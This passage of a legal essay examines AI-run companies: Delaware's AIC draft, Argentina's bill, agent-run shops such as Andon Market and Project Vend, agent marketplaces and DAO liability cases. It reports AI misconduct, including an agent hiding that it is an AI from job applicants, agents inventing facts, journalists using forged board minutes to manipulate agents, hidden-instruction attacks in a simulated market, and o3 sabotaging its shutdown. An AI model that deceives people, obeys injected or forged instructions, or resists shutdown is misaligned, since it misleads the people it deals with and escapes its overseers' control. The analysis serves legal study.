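Suppose the minimum is $50,000 and the café's AIC has no other debts and no assets besides cash. The agent takes on more orders than it can fill and fails to deliver to a hotel company, which has to spend an extra $80,000 to buy coffee elsewhere. A court awards the hotel company that sum.

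| AIC's cash at the time of the breach | What the AIC can pay | What the member must add to restore adequate capital |
|---|---|---|
| $200,000 | $80,000 | Nothing |
| $60,000 | $60,000 | Just over $70,000, including the $20,000 still owed to the hotel |
| $10,000 | $10,000 | Just over $120,000, including the $70,000 still owed to the hotel |

With $200,000, the hotel collects its money from the AIC and the member loses only part of its investment. With $60,000, the AIC was above the minimum when it broke the contract, so the hotel can't sue the member merely for controlling it. (The hotel might reply that $60,000 was never enough for a business that could cause an $80,000 loss.)

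With $10,000, the member loses that defence, but to hold the member liable, the hotel would still have to persuade the court that the AIC was acting as the member's agent or was just its instrument. If the AIC was short of capital because the member had taken money out, the member would also have to return whatever it knew it was not entitled to.

The last column of the table is more controversial. Section 81-402 requires the member to make "additional capital contributions as necessary", and section 81-403 lets a creditor enforce this duty on the AIC's behalf. Read literally, these provisions would make the member pay the hotel in both lower rows. Yet under section 81-303, the member's status alone does not make it personally liable for the AIC's debts, "directly or indirectly, by way of contribution or otherwise". Zeberkiewicz compared this protection to that of any limited liability company,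 whose owners don't normally have to add money after a loss.

The member's lawyers could argue that a duty to restore the company's funds after every loss would leave the member with almost no protection from liability. The hotel's lawyers could answer that the draft expressly lets creditors enforce the contributions, and that this right would be nearly useless if the duty ended as soon as the company ran short of money. A court might compromise by holding the member to the duty while the AIC operates and releasing the member from further contributions after it decides to close the company. The drafters should settle this before anyone relies on either reading.

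Even if an AIC has adequate capital, a member is liable if it used the company for fraud or for a "willful violation of law", which the draft defines to include violations the member should have recognised. The member is also liable if it allowed business that it knew, or should have known, was outside the company's stated purpose. If the café's AIC exists to trade coffee and the owner knowingly lets it speculate on ether, the LLC could have to cover the losses.

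A more basic weakness is that the member is itself a limited company. The café's LLC owes all of these duties, and its owner could have left it with very little money. Applicants must prove they are adequately capitalised when they apply, but the draft does not require the member to stay that way. The hotel could win its case against the LLC and still not collect the last $20,000.

### Closing an AIC

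The member can dissolve an AIC at any time. An AIC also dissolves if it has no member. The grace period that Bayern proposes to extend doesn't apply, so a founder can't leave the agent in charge of a memberless AIC. Creditors, the Secretary of State and the Attorney General can ask the Court of Chancery to close an AIC for cause, such as illegal activity, inadequate capital or 30 days without an AI agent, though the court can choose a milder remedy.

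The sandbox's administrator could suspend a test immediately and order the AIC to close if they had reasonable grounds to believe that the participant was breaking the law or acting against the interests of Delaware's residents. The participant could appeal to the committee, whose decision would be final.

Whoever winds up the company has to collect its assets and pay its debts before the member receives anything. Collecting the assets is easier if the money is in a bank. The draft's definition of cash covers money, currency and unrestricted deposit accounts and does not mention cryptocurrency, so the minimum capital would probably have to be somewhere a court could reach it. But an AIC could keep other assets in a cryptocurrency wallet that only its agent controlled, and shutting down the agent would not recover them.

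The end of a test doesn't itself dissolve the AIC. The participant must stop offering the tested service and ensure that someone meets any continuing obligations, but the AIC has "perpetual duration" unless other law limits it. The draft also has no rule for an AIC that still exists when the Act expires, which matters to anyone who has a long contract with one, such as a landlord with a five-year lease.

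### Whether AI could also run the owner

Section 81-201 prevents one AIC from being the member of another. But a Delaware LLC can be the member, and the draft doesn't require a human to manage the LLC. The café's owner could write an LLC agreement that puts the same AI agent in charge. That agent would then manage the AIC and exercise the member's powers to bring lawsuits, take out profits and replace the manager. The draft makes the member run the business when there is no AI agent, but here that would hand the business to another AI agent or back to the same one.

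A founder could also have the café's AIC acquire the LLC that owns it, so that each company owned the other, as in Bayern's second design. The draft does not stop an AIC from becoming a member of an ordinary LLC, provided that the AIC's stated purpose is broad enough. The ban on AICs owning AICs would not apply, because the AIC would own itself only through the LLC.

People would still appear in the paperwork. The applicant must name an individual as its contact with the committee, and the registered agent needs the details of a human "member representative". The registered agent must also be an established business with a person in the office. None of these people needs the power to overrule the AI, and their roles alone do not make them liable for its debts. The representative acts for the member, so if an AI ran the member, the representative would carry out the AI's instructions.

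The committee could refuse such an applicant, and the administrator could close the AIC if the arrangement came to light later. Discovery might take a while, because the draft regulates transfers of the member's interest in the AIC but not who owns or manages the member. According to Spotlight Delaware, Patibanda-Sanchez hopes to make the AIC rules part of Delaware's ordinary law if the sandbox tests go well. The gap would matter most then, because there might be no committee to review applicants. Legislators could close it by requiring every AIC to identify a human who ultimately controls its member and to report any change.

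### Argentina's bill

Argentina's proposal is part of a bill that would replace its 1972 companies law entirely. President Javier Milei's government sent the bill to Congress on 29 May 2026. The existing law does not provide for companies without people. According to El Cronista, a company's members must be individuals or legal persons that humans represent. In June the deregulation minister, Federico Sturzenegger, defended the bill before a Senate committee. *Sturzenegger defendió la reforma que abre la puerta a empresas con IA* (Muñoz, 2026) lists objections about liability, state oversight, money laundering and jobs.

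The bill introduces two new arrangements, "automated companies" and a type of company based on the DAO. iProfesional's *Habilitarían empresas manejadas por inteligencia artificial y sin empleados* (2026) describes the plan as legalising digital entities that autonomous systems administer. The rules for the DAO type show how much of the work the bill as submitted would still give to humans:

| | Delaware's AIC | Argentina's DAO company |
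|---|---|---|
| Who founds it | A Delaware entity that the sandbox committee has admitted | A promoter, who signs the founding document and registers the company |
| Who manages it | An AI agent | One or more human administrators, whose names go in the public register, while a blockchain protocol handles operations |
| Who owns it | A single member | Holders of digital tokens, after identity checks |
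| Who may have to pay besides the company | The member, if it fails to provide enough capital, commits fraud or strays from the stated purpose | The promoter, for obligations incurred before registration, and administrators who cause harm deliberately, abuse their powers or break the law |

The DAO company would dissolve if its main protocol became permanently impossible to run, or if somebody changed the protocol so that it no longer identified token holders. Regulators could ask how the technology works, but would need a court order to see parts that are trade secrets.

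Milei's government promotes the idea as the "non-human corporation". Stanciuc (2026), in *Argentina's AI-run companies plan still can't do without humans*, describes this as a company that AI agents or robots would operate and that could own property and make contracts without human shareholders. She points out that the bill relies on humans more than Milei's pitch suggests. Even the most autonomous format needs a human representative for any act that requires a person's signature, and a human promoter with unlimited liability for the company's obligations at formation.

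The promoter's unlimited liability for obligations from the company's formation ends once the company has registered properly and taken them over. If a registered DAO company failed to pay a coffee supplier, the supplier could normally claim only against the company's assets. It would have to prove misconduct to claim against an administrator. The bill's special rules for DAO companies include no equivalent of the duty to keep an AIC adequately capitalised.

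Press coverage has also been unclear about who the legal person would be. ABC Color's *Milei y su plan de crear un "laboratorio de impunidad artificial"* (2026), a report from the news agency EFE, states that the bill gives legal personality to artificial intelligence. Under the DAO provisions, however, the company is the legal person and the software has no rights of its own. Daniel Vítolo, a former head of the agency that supervises companies in Buenos Aires, said in Perfil's *Ex titular de la Inspección General de Justicia* (2026) that the media had reported more than the bill contained, and that AI was not yet a subject of law in Argentina. He would like to make it one in order to regulate it.

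The bill would also let ordinary companies use AI systems in their administration. Petra Cremaschi, in *La Inteligencia Artificial aplicada al órgano de administración de sociedades*, asks how this would affect administrators' duty of diligence and their liability. An administrator could be blamed for approving whatever the software recommends without checking it, or for ignoring a good warning from it. Many more businesses would probably face this problem than would become DAO companies.

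Automated companies were the most contentious part of the bill, and drew comment from experts in La Nación's *Las incógnitas y oportunidades alrededor de las sociedades administradas por IA* (2026) and from the historian Yuval Noah Harari. On 19 August, the government revised the bill so that companies run by AI would have to include a responsible person, according to iProfesional's *El Gobierno dio marcha atrás con las sociedades automatizadas sin participación humana* (2026). El Día's *Reformar las reformas* (2026) reported that automated companies were the main subject of the changes, which followed weeks of objections while the Senate was considering the bill.

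The effect of the retreat depends on what that person must do. Someone with real control over the software and liability for its misconduct would resemble an ordinary director, while someone who only received legal papers would be closer to the hired nominees that LoPucki described, and the software would run the company much as before. A separate bill in the lower house, the Cámara de Diputados, also covers automated companies and DAOs, as well as the identification of companies' real owners. It is titled *Régimen de Modernización Societaria, Jurisdicción Ágil y Responsabilidad Humana (SIMOSO)*, or "Regime for Corporate Modernization, Agile Jurisdiction and Human Responsibility".

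The retreat did not satisfy the critics. In late September, the experts EFE interviewed called the government's bill, which was still awaiting approval, a leap into the void that would turn the country into a "laboratory of artificial impunity".

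## What AI agents have done when running businesses and trading with each other

AI agents already run a few small shops without the new kinds of company proposed in Delaware and Argentina. An ordinary company backs each shop and signs whatever needs a signature. These trials, and experiments in which agents trade with one another, support three findings. Agents can perform many institutional acts, such as placing orders and making job offers. People can deceive agents about who has authority. Groups of agents can settle on shared conventions, although a convention does not by itself give anyone a right or a duty.

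### Andon Market

Andon Labs, a start-up that tests AI agents in real businesses, opened Andon Market in San Francisco in April 2026. Andon Labs signed a three-year lease and put an agent called Luna in charge, with a budget of $100,000, a company card, internet access and instructions to open a shop and make a profit. Luna designed the brand, chose the stock, set the prices and opening hours, commissioned a muralist and hired staff. In August, Luna was running on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, according to The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human* (2026). Customers buy books, candles and prints by picking up a telephone and talking to Luna.

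| Act | Luna's part | Andon Labs' part |
|---|---|---|
| Renting the premises | Designed the shop | Signed the lease |
| Buying stock | Chose the goods and placed orders | Provided the money and the card |
| Hiring | Advertised, interviewed and made offers | Became the legal employer |
| Dismissing a worker | Recommended it after prompting | Reviewed the recommendation and carried it out |

Software can't hold a bank account in its own name, so Luna can spend money only while a company lets it.

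Luna interviewed applicants by phone and offered some of them work after a single call of five to fifteen minutes. It sometimes disclosed that it was an AI only if applicants asked, reasoning that disclosure would "likely deter good applicants". Luna hired two full-time workers, but Fortune (2026) reports that Andon Labs is their formal employer and that their pay is guaranteed.

Andon Market's *On Running a Real Business*, a post in Luna's name, describes arranging to sell artists' work on consignment, which normally means the artist owns each piece until a customer buys it. According to the post, Luna makes most decisions without human input and asks "the Board" when it lacks a tool or is unsure about strategy. This is weak evidence of Luna's independence because it comes from the agent under test. OECD's *AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions* (2026), an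 AI-generated entry in an incident database, lists false statements about the shop among Luna's failures.

Andon Market's website calls the shop "AI-owned" and attributes a slogan to "Luna, Owner". Luna is not a legal person, so it can't own a shop. It has a manager's job and a good deal of control over the stock.

In June, two doctors from a Boston hospital tried to buy mugs from the shop while Luna was offline. The human employee had no authority to take cash or a card, so the shop couldn't make the sale. The doctors spent about two weeks arranging the purchase by email, and the mugs arrived broken.

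Several news outlets reported in August that Luna had fired a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written an attendance policy months earlier, and had issued warnings and arranged extra training, but then lost track of the policy. Someone at Andon Labs told it to look the policy up and reconsider whether the worker was suitable. Even then, Luna first recommended a formal warning. According to Scottish Legal News' *And finally… misanthropic*, it agreed to dismiss the worker after a human told it about the previous warnings and prompted it further. Andon Labs' staff started the process, steered it and made the final decision. Lukas Petersson, a co-founder, thought a human boss would probably have fired the worker much sooner.

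The shop had not made a profit by August, and Andon Labs said it had never expected one. Ynetnews' *AI agent put in charge of human workers* reports that the balance fell from $100,000 to $61,200, a drop Petersson blamed on Luna's lenient management. Some of the $38,800 presumably paid for fittings and unsold stock, so the trading loss may be smaller. In September, Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) linked to a local reporter's account under a headline about an empty shop losing money fast.

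By December, Luna was running on a much newer model. A photograph in KQED's *When Your Boss Is AI (And Can Fire You)* shows a tablet on the counter with the words "Claude Fable 5.2" and an unexplained figure of $26,247.21. If that is the remaining balance, the shop had used almost three-quarters of its starting money in under eight months. Anthropic released the model in November, so it can have run the shop for only a small part of that time.

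Andon Labs has also leased a café in Stockholm and put an agent called Mona in charge. Willison (2026), in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, quotes the company's account of the first week, when Mona ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen with no stove. The staff pointed out that the eggs would probably explode in the high-speed oven Mona suggested instead. Mona also bought 22.5 kilos of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches. Poor orders like these can still create debts.

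### Forged documents and a disputed chief executive

Before opening shops, Andon Labs worked with Anthropic on Project Vend, in which an agent called Claudius ran office vending machines. Claudius researched products, set prices and haggled with customers on Slack, a workplace chat service, while people stocked the shelves.

*We Let AI Run Our Office Vending Machine* (The Wall Street Journal, 2025) describes a three-week trial of Claudius in the newspaper's newsroom in late 2025. The first version, which ran on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, initially refused to buy a PlayStation 5. Then nearly 70 journalists joined the chat. One made up a company rule about disclosing someone's identity in the chat, told Claudius it was breaking that rule, and demanded that it stop charging for goods. Claudius cut every price to zero. It also approved the purchase of a PlayStation 5 and a live fish and gave both away.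 It was soon more than $1,000 in debt.

The second version ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5, could place orders of up to $80 without human approval, and reported to another AI agent, a chief executive called Seymour Cash. For a while it rejected requests for lower prices. Then the reporter Katherine Long produced a PDF purporting to show that the business was a Delaware public-benefit corporation whose mission included fun for the newspaper's staff. She also produced fake minutes in which a board of directors suspended Seymour's power to approve decisions and stopped all sales for profit.

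Claudius told Seymour that the minutes appeared to be fabricated, in what looked like an attempt to usurp its authority. Seymour replied that they should accept no instructions until a board member confirmed the meeting. After the two agents discussed it further, Seymour accepted the board's decision anyway, and everything was free again.

Seymour's demand for confirmation was sensible, but Seymour assumed that there was a board. Long had invented one and named people in the Slack channel as its members. If any of them had confirmed the minutes, the agents would have been relying on people who were directors only according to the forgery. The agents needed evidence from outside the conversation about who had appointed them. People fall for forged documents too, but a human manager would normally know who had hired them and could phone that person.

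Long gained control of the prices but no authority over the business. Her minutes had an effect only because two agents treated them as valid, and the organisers could restore the old instructions at any time.

Similar confusion arose in Anthropic's offices during the second phase of the project, which used Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a vote to name the chief executive agent. An employee called Mihir suggested "Big Dawg". A colleague persuaded Claudius, without evidence, that their whole part of the company had voted for that name, and then proposed changing it to "Big Mihir". Claudius treated the votes for a name as votes for a person and announced that Mihir himself had been elected chief executive, though nobody had called an election for that post. The organisers, who had already chosen Seymour for the job, had to take back control.

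Claudius also tried to hire a member of staff as a security officer after hearing about thefts from its fridge. It offered $10 an hour, below California's minimum wage. When someone explained that it had no authority to employ people, it replied that the offer would need the chief executive's approval anyway. The chief executive, Seymour, was also software and couldn't employ anyone.

In another episode, an engineer asked Claudius to lock in a price for onions to be bought in January. Seymour drafted terms for 400 pounds at $0.65 a pound. The engineer would buy the onions elsewhere, and one side would then pay the other the difference between the agreed price and the market price. The contract was illegal, because the United States banned trading in onion futures in 1958, but neither agent noticed until another employee told them.

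The first phase, in spring 2025, used Claude 3.7 Sonnet. *Project Vend* (Willison) quotes Claudius's instructions, which began "You are the owner of a vending machine". Such an instruction can make a model act like an owner but can't give it ownership of the machine. Claudius later falsely claimed to have signed its first contract with Andon Labs in person at 742 Evergreen Terrace, the Simpsons' home in the cartoon. *American startup lets its AI assistant run its shop* (Edwards, 2025) counts "non-existent deals with Simpsons characters" among Claudius's failures. Anthropic concluded that it would not hire Claudius.

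These mistakes had different causes. Claudius itself made up the contract signing, while Long gave it false evidence of the board's decision. In the onion deal, the agents understood what the engineer was proposing but overlooked the law. Better detection of forgeries would have helped only with the false evidence about the board.

### Whether later models do better

The shops' trading improved in the second phase at Anthropic, when the business expanded from San Francisco to New York and London. Weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared. Claudius had better tools, including a record of what it had paid for each item. Anthropic also made it check costs and delivery times before quoting a price, and considered this one of the most useful changes.

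The chief executive agent, Seymour, contributed less. Discounts fell by about 80% after it arrived, but it approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them, and tripled the number of refunds. Seymour and Claudius ran on the same underlying model, so they shared many blind spots, and a second agent is a poor check on the first one's authority if the same argument can persuade both.

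The evidence of better judgement about authority is weaker. Sonnet 4.5 recognised Long's minutes as probable forgeries, whereas a much cruder trick had worked on Sonnet 3.7. But Sonnet 4.5 did not stick to its conclusion. Anthropic and Andon Labs suggested that the model lost track of its goals and rules because the conversation had grown so long. Anthropic also suspects that training models to be helpful made them too eager to please customers.

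The instructions, tools and tricks changed along with the model, so this was not a controlled comparison. Anthropic's Logan Graham also said the newsroom model had fewer safeguards than the models the company's ordinary users get.

Luna's known mistakes at Andon Market are less dramatic. It forgot its own policy and ordered 1,000 toilet seat covers for the staff bathroom, then put the surplus on sale. It also tried to hire a painter who lived in Afghanistan. But unlike the journalists, Luna's customers have not been systematically trying to fool the agent they deal with. Apparently nobody has published a test in which people show forged company documents to an agent running a shop on a model as recent as Fable 5.2. Models have improved so much since 2025 that they might pass Long's test, but it would be unwise to give one control of a company without running the test first.

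An operator could list the people who may change prices or replace the chief executive in a file that only the operator can edit, and have the payment software refuse instructions from anyone else. A forger would then have to get past these controls as well as persuade the agent.

### Agents that trade with each other

In December 2025, Anthropic ran a market in which AI agents bought and sold its employees' belongings. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes how 69 volunteers told Claude what they wanted to sell, what they might buy and how they wanted to negotiate. Each volunteer received a budget of $100. Their agents then posted ads on Slack, made offers and closed deals without asking the volunteers to approve anything.

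The agents made 186 deals, worth just over $4,000 in total, across more than 500 listed items. They had no fixed format for offers and had to find trading partners, bargain and reach agreement in ordinary language. Afterwards, the employees met and exchanged the goods, and one received the same model of snowboard he already owned.

Anthropic ran four versions of the market. In two of them, all the agents used Claude Opus 4.5, the company's best model at the time. In the other two, each volunteer's agent had an even chance of using the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 instead. The volunteers did not know which version was real until they completed a survey about all four.

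Only one of the four markets, an Opus-only one, produced real sales. The agents in the other three also agreed on goods and prices, but nobody had to hand anything over. The sales in the one market were real because Anthropic had chosen that market to count and the volunteers had agreed beforehand to honour its results. The three simulated markets resemble Anscombe's film set, except that the volunteers learned only afterwards which deals had been real.

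Opus negotiated better than Haiku. Anthropic looked at the 161 items that sold at least twice across the four markets and estimated that Opus sellers got $2.68 more for the same item than Haiku sellers, and Opus buyers paid $2.45 less. The median price was $12. In one case, the same seller sold the same broken bicycle to the same buyer for $65 when represented by Opus and $38 when represented by Haiku. Hadfield and Koh cite an earlier study that also found large differences in how well AI agents bargain.

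The volunteers hardly noticed the difference between Opus and Haiku. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, deals by Opus scored 4.05 and deals by Haiku 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 11 preferred their results with Haiku. Asking an agent to bargain aggressively made no statistically significant difference once Anthropic accounted for the higher asking prices of sellers who did so.

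The participants were colleagues trading spare belongings with money from their employer, so they had little reason to cheat. Even so, one agent invented a story about moving house while arranging a day out with somebody's dog. That did no harm, but if an agent invented a fact about a used car, its user could face a claim for misrepresentation.

Microsoft researchers studied a less friendly setting in *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), where 100 customer agents looked for meals or home repairs among 300 business agents. The customers, businesses and payments were simulated. Each customer agent searched the listings, exchanged messages with businesses and paid for a proposal. The researchers tested models including GPT-4o, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and several smaller open models.

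The best models came close to the best possible results for customers when the search tool gave them ideal matches, but did worse when they had more options. They also tended to accept the first proposal that arrived, which made a quick reply 10 to 30 times as valuable as a better offer. Some business agents tried to cheat by claiming false awards or hiding instructions in their messages. Claude Sonnet 4 resisted these attacks, while GPT-4o sent all its payments to the businesses that used hidden instructions.

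Falsely claiming an award is claiming a status, much like Long's claim that a board had met. In a market, the customer's agent also has to judge such claims when they come from strangers who profit if it misjudges them. Newer models have replaced all the models in the study, so its figures are more useful for deciding which weaknesses to test for than for estimating how often a current agent would fail.

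### Conventions among language models

In both markets, people had decided in advance what would count as a sale. *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (Ariel Flint Ashery, Luca Maria Aiello and Andrea Baronchelli, *Science Advances*, 2025) examined whether language models could develop a shared rule that nobody had given them.

Their experiments used the naming game. In each round, the program pairs two agents at random, and each picks a name, such as a letter, from the same list. Both agents gain points if their choices match and lose points otherwise. Each agent sees only its own last few games. It has no information that it belongs to a larger group, and it can't discuss the choice with its partner.

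Suppose an agent picks Q and its partner happens to do the same. Both now have a reason to try Q again, and their next partners may copy it after a failed match. The agents use several names at first, but one eventually spreads through the whole group. The researchers observed this in groups of 24 to 200 agents, using Claude 3.5 Sonnet and three versions of Meta's Llama.

They also found that a group could favour a particular name even when individual agents, asked without any memory of earlier games, showed no preference for it. The bias came from the interactions, so testing one agent at a time would not reveal which convention a group would adopt.

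In a further experiment, the researchers added agents that always used the same alternative name. When there were enough of these agents, the rest of the group abandoned its convention and adopted theirs. The share needed ranged from a few per cent of the group to about two-thirds, depending on the model and on which name the group had settled on. Someone who controlled a small share of the agents in a market might therefore be able to change how all of them behave, without deceiving any of them about a fact.

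Such a convention is real, but it doesn't give the agents rights against each other. If the group has settled on Q and one agent picks M, its partner loses points. The partner can't demand compensation, excuse the other agent from using Q, or sell its expectation to a third agent. The café's supplier, by contrast, could demand payment of the €600 debt, forgive it, or sell it.

A minority of agents can also replace Q with M simply by using M. A debt is more like the promises in Searle's argument, because it binds the debtor even if many other people don't pay their debts.

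Gurney and Morstatter make a similar distinction with the example of two people who share a bag of sweets and follow an unspoken rule that neither finishes it before the other has had some. The rule governs the use of something scarce, but it does not transfer a claim or settle an obligation. They consider an arrangement economic if it meets either of two conditions. The first is that separate parties create or exchange claims, and each gives something in return. The second is that the parties keep accounts in a common unit, the balances limit what they can do, and changes to the accounts create or discharge claims. Project Deal meets the first condition because its agents exchanged claims to goods and money on their users' behalf. The naming game meets neither because its points are only a score.

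Hadfield and Koh describe experiments in which independent AI pricing agents learned to keep prices above the competitive level, and evidence of a similar effect after German petrol stations began using algorithmic pricing in 2017. If one seller's program starts charging less, rival sellers may lose money, but they can't sue that seller for breaking the pattern. Competition law in most countries would forbid an actual agreement to keep prices high.

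A convention among agents could become a duty only if they treated breaking it as a wrong against somebody, who could then object or forgive it. Agents could do some of this without human help, for example by keeping a shared list of agents that break promises and refusing to trade with them. On Hindriks and Guala's theory, this arrangement might already be an institution. But a supplier who went to court to collect €600 from one of these agents would still have to show which person or company owed the money.

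## Who is liable when an AI-run or code-run entity causes harm

A supplier with an unpaid bill, or a customer harmed by an AI agent, needs a defendant that a court can identify and that can pay. If the business is a registered company, the claimant can sue the company. Many DAOs never registered, and some of their founders apparently hoped this would leave nobody to sue. American courts have so far rejected that idea, and the people behind an unregistered DAO may be worse off than the owners of a company.

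### Ooki DAO

From 2019, bZeroX LLC ran a platform on Ethereum where users could borrow to bet on cryptocurrency prices. In August 2021, it handed control to a DAO, later renamed Ooki DAO, whose token holders voted on how to run the platform. The platform worked as before and kept collecting fees. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates American derivatives markets, alleged that the founders expected the change to put the platform beyond regulators' reach.

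The CFTC sued Ooki DAO in September 2022 for running an illegal trading platform and failing to check customers' identities. Ooki DAO had no address or registered agent, so the CFTC sent the legal papers through the help chat box on the DAO's website and posted a notice in its online forum. Judge William Orrick of the US District Court for the Northern District of California accepted this in the *Order Granting Plaintiff's Motion for Alternative Service* (2022).

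Industry groups and the investment firms Paradigm and Andreessen Horowitz objected. When it emerged that the CFTC knew who two token holders were, Orrick told it to serve them as well. *CFTC Must Serve Ooki DAO Founders After Chat Box Uproar* (Jarvis, 2022) identifies them as the DAO's original founders. Orrick then upheld the service. The papers had prompted a lot of discussion in the forum, so the DAO's members plainly knew about the case, according to Baker McKenzie's *Service of Process on a DAO* (2022).

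Nobody came to court to defend Ooki DAO. The CFTC had argued that everyone who voted with the DAO's tokens was a member with unlimited liability, according to the law firm Seward & Kissel. Blockworks' *Ooki DAO loses to CFTC after refusal to contest case* quotes a lawyer who said that anyone who appeared might identify themselves as a member and risk having to pay.

Orrick therefore took the CFTC's factual allegations as true. In the *Order Granting Motion for Default Judgment* (2023), he treated Ooki DAO as an unincorporated association, roughly a group of people who act together for a shared purpose without forming a company. The statute's definition of "person" includes associations, so the DAO could break the law without ever having registered. He imposed a penalty of $643,542, or $214,514 for each of three violations, and ordered its website removed. According to the CFTC (2023), the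 judgment also permanently banned the DAO from trading and from registering with the agency. The judgment was against the DAO, and Orrick did not order any individual token holder to pay.

### Lido DAO

Lido lets people pool their ether and earn a share of the rewards that Ethereum pays to validators. Holders of its LDO token vote on how to run the service. Andrew Samuels bought about 132 of these tokens on an exchange in 2023, sold them at a loss, and sued, claiming they were unregistered securities. Lido's founders were in Cyprus, on a remote Australian island and at an unknown address, so he also sued four investment firms that had bought tokens.

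In *Samuels v. Lido DAO* (2024), a company called Dolphin CL appeared in court to argue that Lido was only software and that nobody could sue it. Judge Vince Chhabria replied that Lido allegedly had a treasury, made decisions by vote and employed more than 70 people, and that these were the actions of "an entity run by people".

Under California law, two or more persons who carry on a business for profit as co-owners form a general partnership, "whether or not the persons intend to form a partnership". Each partner is normally liable for all of the partnership's debts. If Samuels won, he could collect everything from one investment firm, which would then have to seek contributions from the other partners. Chhabria let the case go ahead against three of the firms:

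| Investor | Alleged involvement | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Paradigm | Bought 100 million tokens and helped guide Lido's development | Remained a defendant |
| Andreessen Horowitz | Bought $70 million worth of tokens and said it would take part in governance | Remained a defendant |
| Dragonfly | Bought $25 million worth of tokens and voted to sell itself more | Remained a defendant, in what Chhabria called a closer call |
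| Robot Ventures | Joined a purchase of 30 million tokens, with no alleged part in governance | Dismissed, though Samuels could try to add it again if he found evidence |

At this stage, Chhabria had to assume that Samuels's allegations were true. He left open whether the partnership consisted of the founders alone, the large investors too, or everyone who held a token. In September 2025, the court ruled that the defendants had waived any right to move the dispute to private arbitration because they had spent too long litigating it (Donoho 2025, *Key Crypto Class Action Trends And Rulings In 2025*). There appears to be no final ruling on who the partners are. Another federal court in California had already allowed a similar partnership claim over bZx DAO, later renamed Ooki DAO, according to Patton Sullivan Brodehl's *The “DAO Jungle” Chronicles*.

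Participants who refuse a legal form can therefore end up without limited liability. Suppose the café's owner and a friend have an AI agent run an online coffee shop and never form a company. A court could find that they are partners and make either of them pay all the shop's debts. If they had registered an LLC, each would normally have risked only the money they put in. An owner who did this alone would owe the debts personally, because the agent is not a person and can't be a partner.

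These cases offer less guidance on software that actually runs without people. Dolphin's argument failed because of Lido's alleged employees and votes, and it would be stronger for something like the unchangeable Tornado Cash pools. Someone harmed by an agent that its founder abandoned long ago might still sue the founder for releasing it, but would probably have to prove that the release was careless.

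### California's AB 316

A California statute, AB 316, in force since January 2026, removes one defence to such claims. A defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm can't argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Air Canada tried a similar argument about its chatbot in *Moffatt*.

AB 316 takes away an excuse, but it doesn't make the café automatically liable. Suppose the café's agent wrongly tells a customer with a nut allergy that a cake is nut-free. If the customer sues for negligence, they must still prove that the café owed them a duty of care, that it was careless (perhaps because nobody had tested the agent's answers about ingredients) and that this caused their injury. The café can argue that it could not have foreseen the mistake, or that the developer was partly to blame.

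Blycha and colleagues argue that it should not help the café to say that nobody can foresee what a language model will write. The legal test is whether a defendant could foresee the kind of harm, not exactly how it would happen, and published incidents have shown that agents exceed their instructions. Their argument is convincing for a false statement about nuts, but less so if the café's stock-ordering agent breaks into a neighbour's computer network. However, California's lawsuit against OpenAI, filed in November 2026 after its agents' alleged cyberattacks, will make that kind of harm harder to call unforeseeable.

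Lawmakers could go further and impose *strict liability*, which would make whoever deploys an agent pay for the harm it causes even if they were careful. Blycha and colleagues warn that businesses may avoid using agents if they can't trace or insure the risk. Blycha and colleagues have an interest in this debate because they are promoting their own registration system.

Both approaches only help a claimant who can find the person who developed or used the agent.

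### Thin and thick identity

In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) imagine a man in 2030 whose AI assistant offers to speed up his internet connection. He agrees. The assistant makes seventeen copies of itself, consults another company's model and sends small, cheap models to examine nearby routers. Three months later, FBI agents tell him that his home network has been using a defence contractor's network. The small models no longer exist, the other systems all claim to have followed instructions, and nobody recognises the agent that approved the connection.

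Investigators would want to know which human to hold responsible. That requires tying each AI action to a human principal, which Arbel and colleagues call the problem of *thin identity*. Banks do something similar when they check who owns an account.

*Thick identity* means picking out the AI agents themselves by sorting models, copies and subagents into lasting units that each have a coherent set of goals. Arbel and colleagues think the law will need this because even a careful user often can't predict or monitor what an agent does. They compare holding only the user liable to punishing only Walmart when one of its employees goes on a murderous rampage. That would do nothing to deter the employee, who is best placed to prevent the killings.

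A penalty deters an agent only if it affects something the agent is trying to achieve. Arbel and colleagues illustrate this with identical twins, Anna and Betty, whom nobody can tell apart. Anna is blamed for everything. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna will not change Betty's behaviour. If the twins are equally happy whenever either succeeds, Anna will gladly confess to Betty's crimes, and a court would have to punish both to deter either. The right number of defendants therefore depends on the twins' goals rather than on how many bodies they have.

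Copying makes both kinds of identity difficult to establish. An agent can create a copy in seconds, give it a task and delete it, whereas setting up a false human identity takes some effort. Copies can also claim to be other agents, and users who fear liability have a reason to keep vague records. Even a complete record of which copy did what would not show whether the copies were pursuing one goal or several. For example, two exact copies might share the goal of getting a customer a flight, or each might have the goal of booking it itself.

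Swarms add further problems because they can combine models from different companies and replace members one at a time until none of the originals remain. Outsiders see only behaviour, and agents with different goals can behave alike. Arbel and colleagues cite tests by Palisade Research in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged its own shutdown in 79 of 100 runs. Models that already resisted shutdown did so more often when told that no other copy existed. This suggests some models treat a copy's survival as partly their own, but a reaction to one sentence in a prompt is weak evidence of a stable goal.

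### How an A-corp would work

Arbel and colleagues' solution is the A-corp, which humans would own and AIs would run. If the café's owner set one up to sell coffee online, it would work like this:

1. The owner registers the A-corp under their own name in a public register. A later sale of the company takes effect only when the register records it.
2. The owner puts money into the company, which is a legal person.
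3. The owner gives an AI manager a master key, which produces the company's digital certificate. An action that carries the certificate is legally the company's. Without it, the company has done nothing.
4. The manager gives other AIs limited permissions, called tokens. One copy may compare coffee prices, and another may spend up to $100. The manager can cancel a token at any time.
5. A supplier's software checks each order against the register. If the order exceeds the agent's recorded limit, the check fails and there is no deal.
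6. If the company breaks a contract or harms somebody, the victim can sue it and collect from its assets. Investigators can follow the signatures back through the tokens to the company and its owner.

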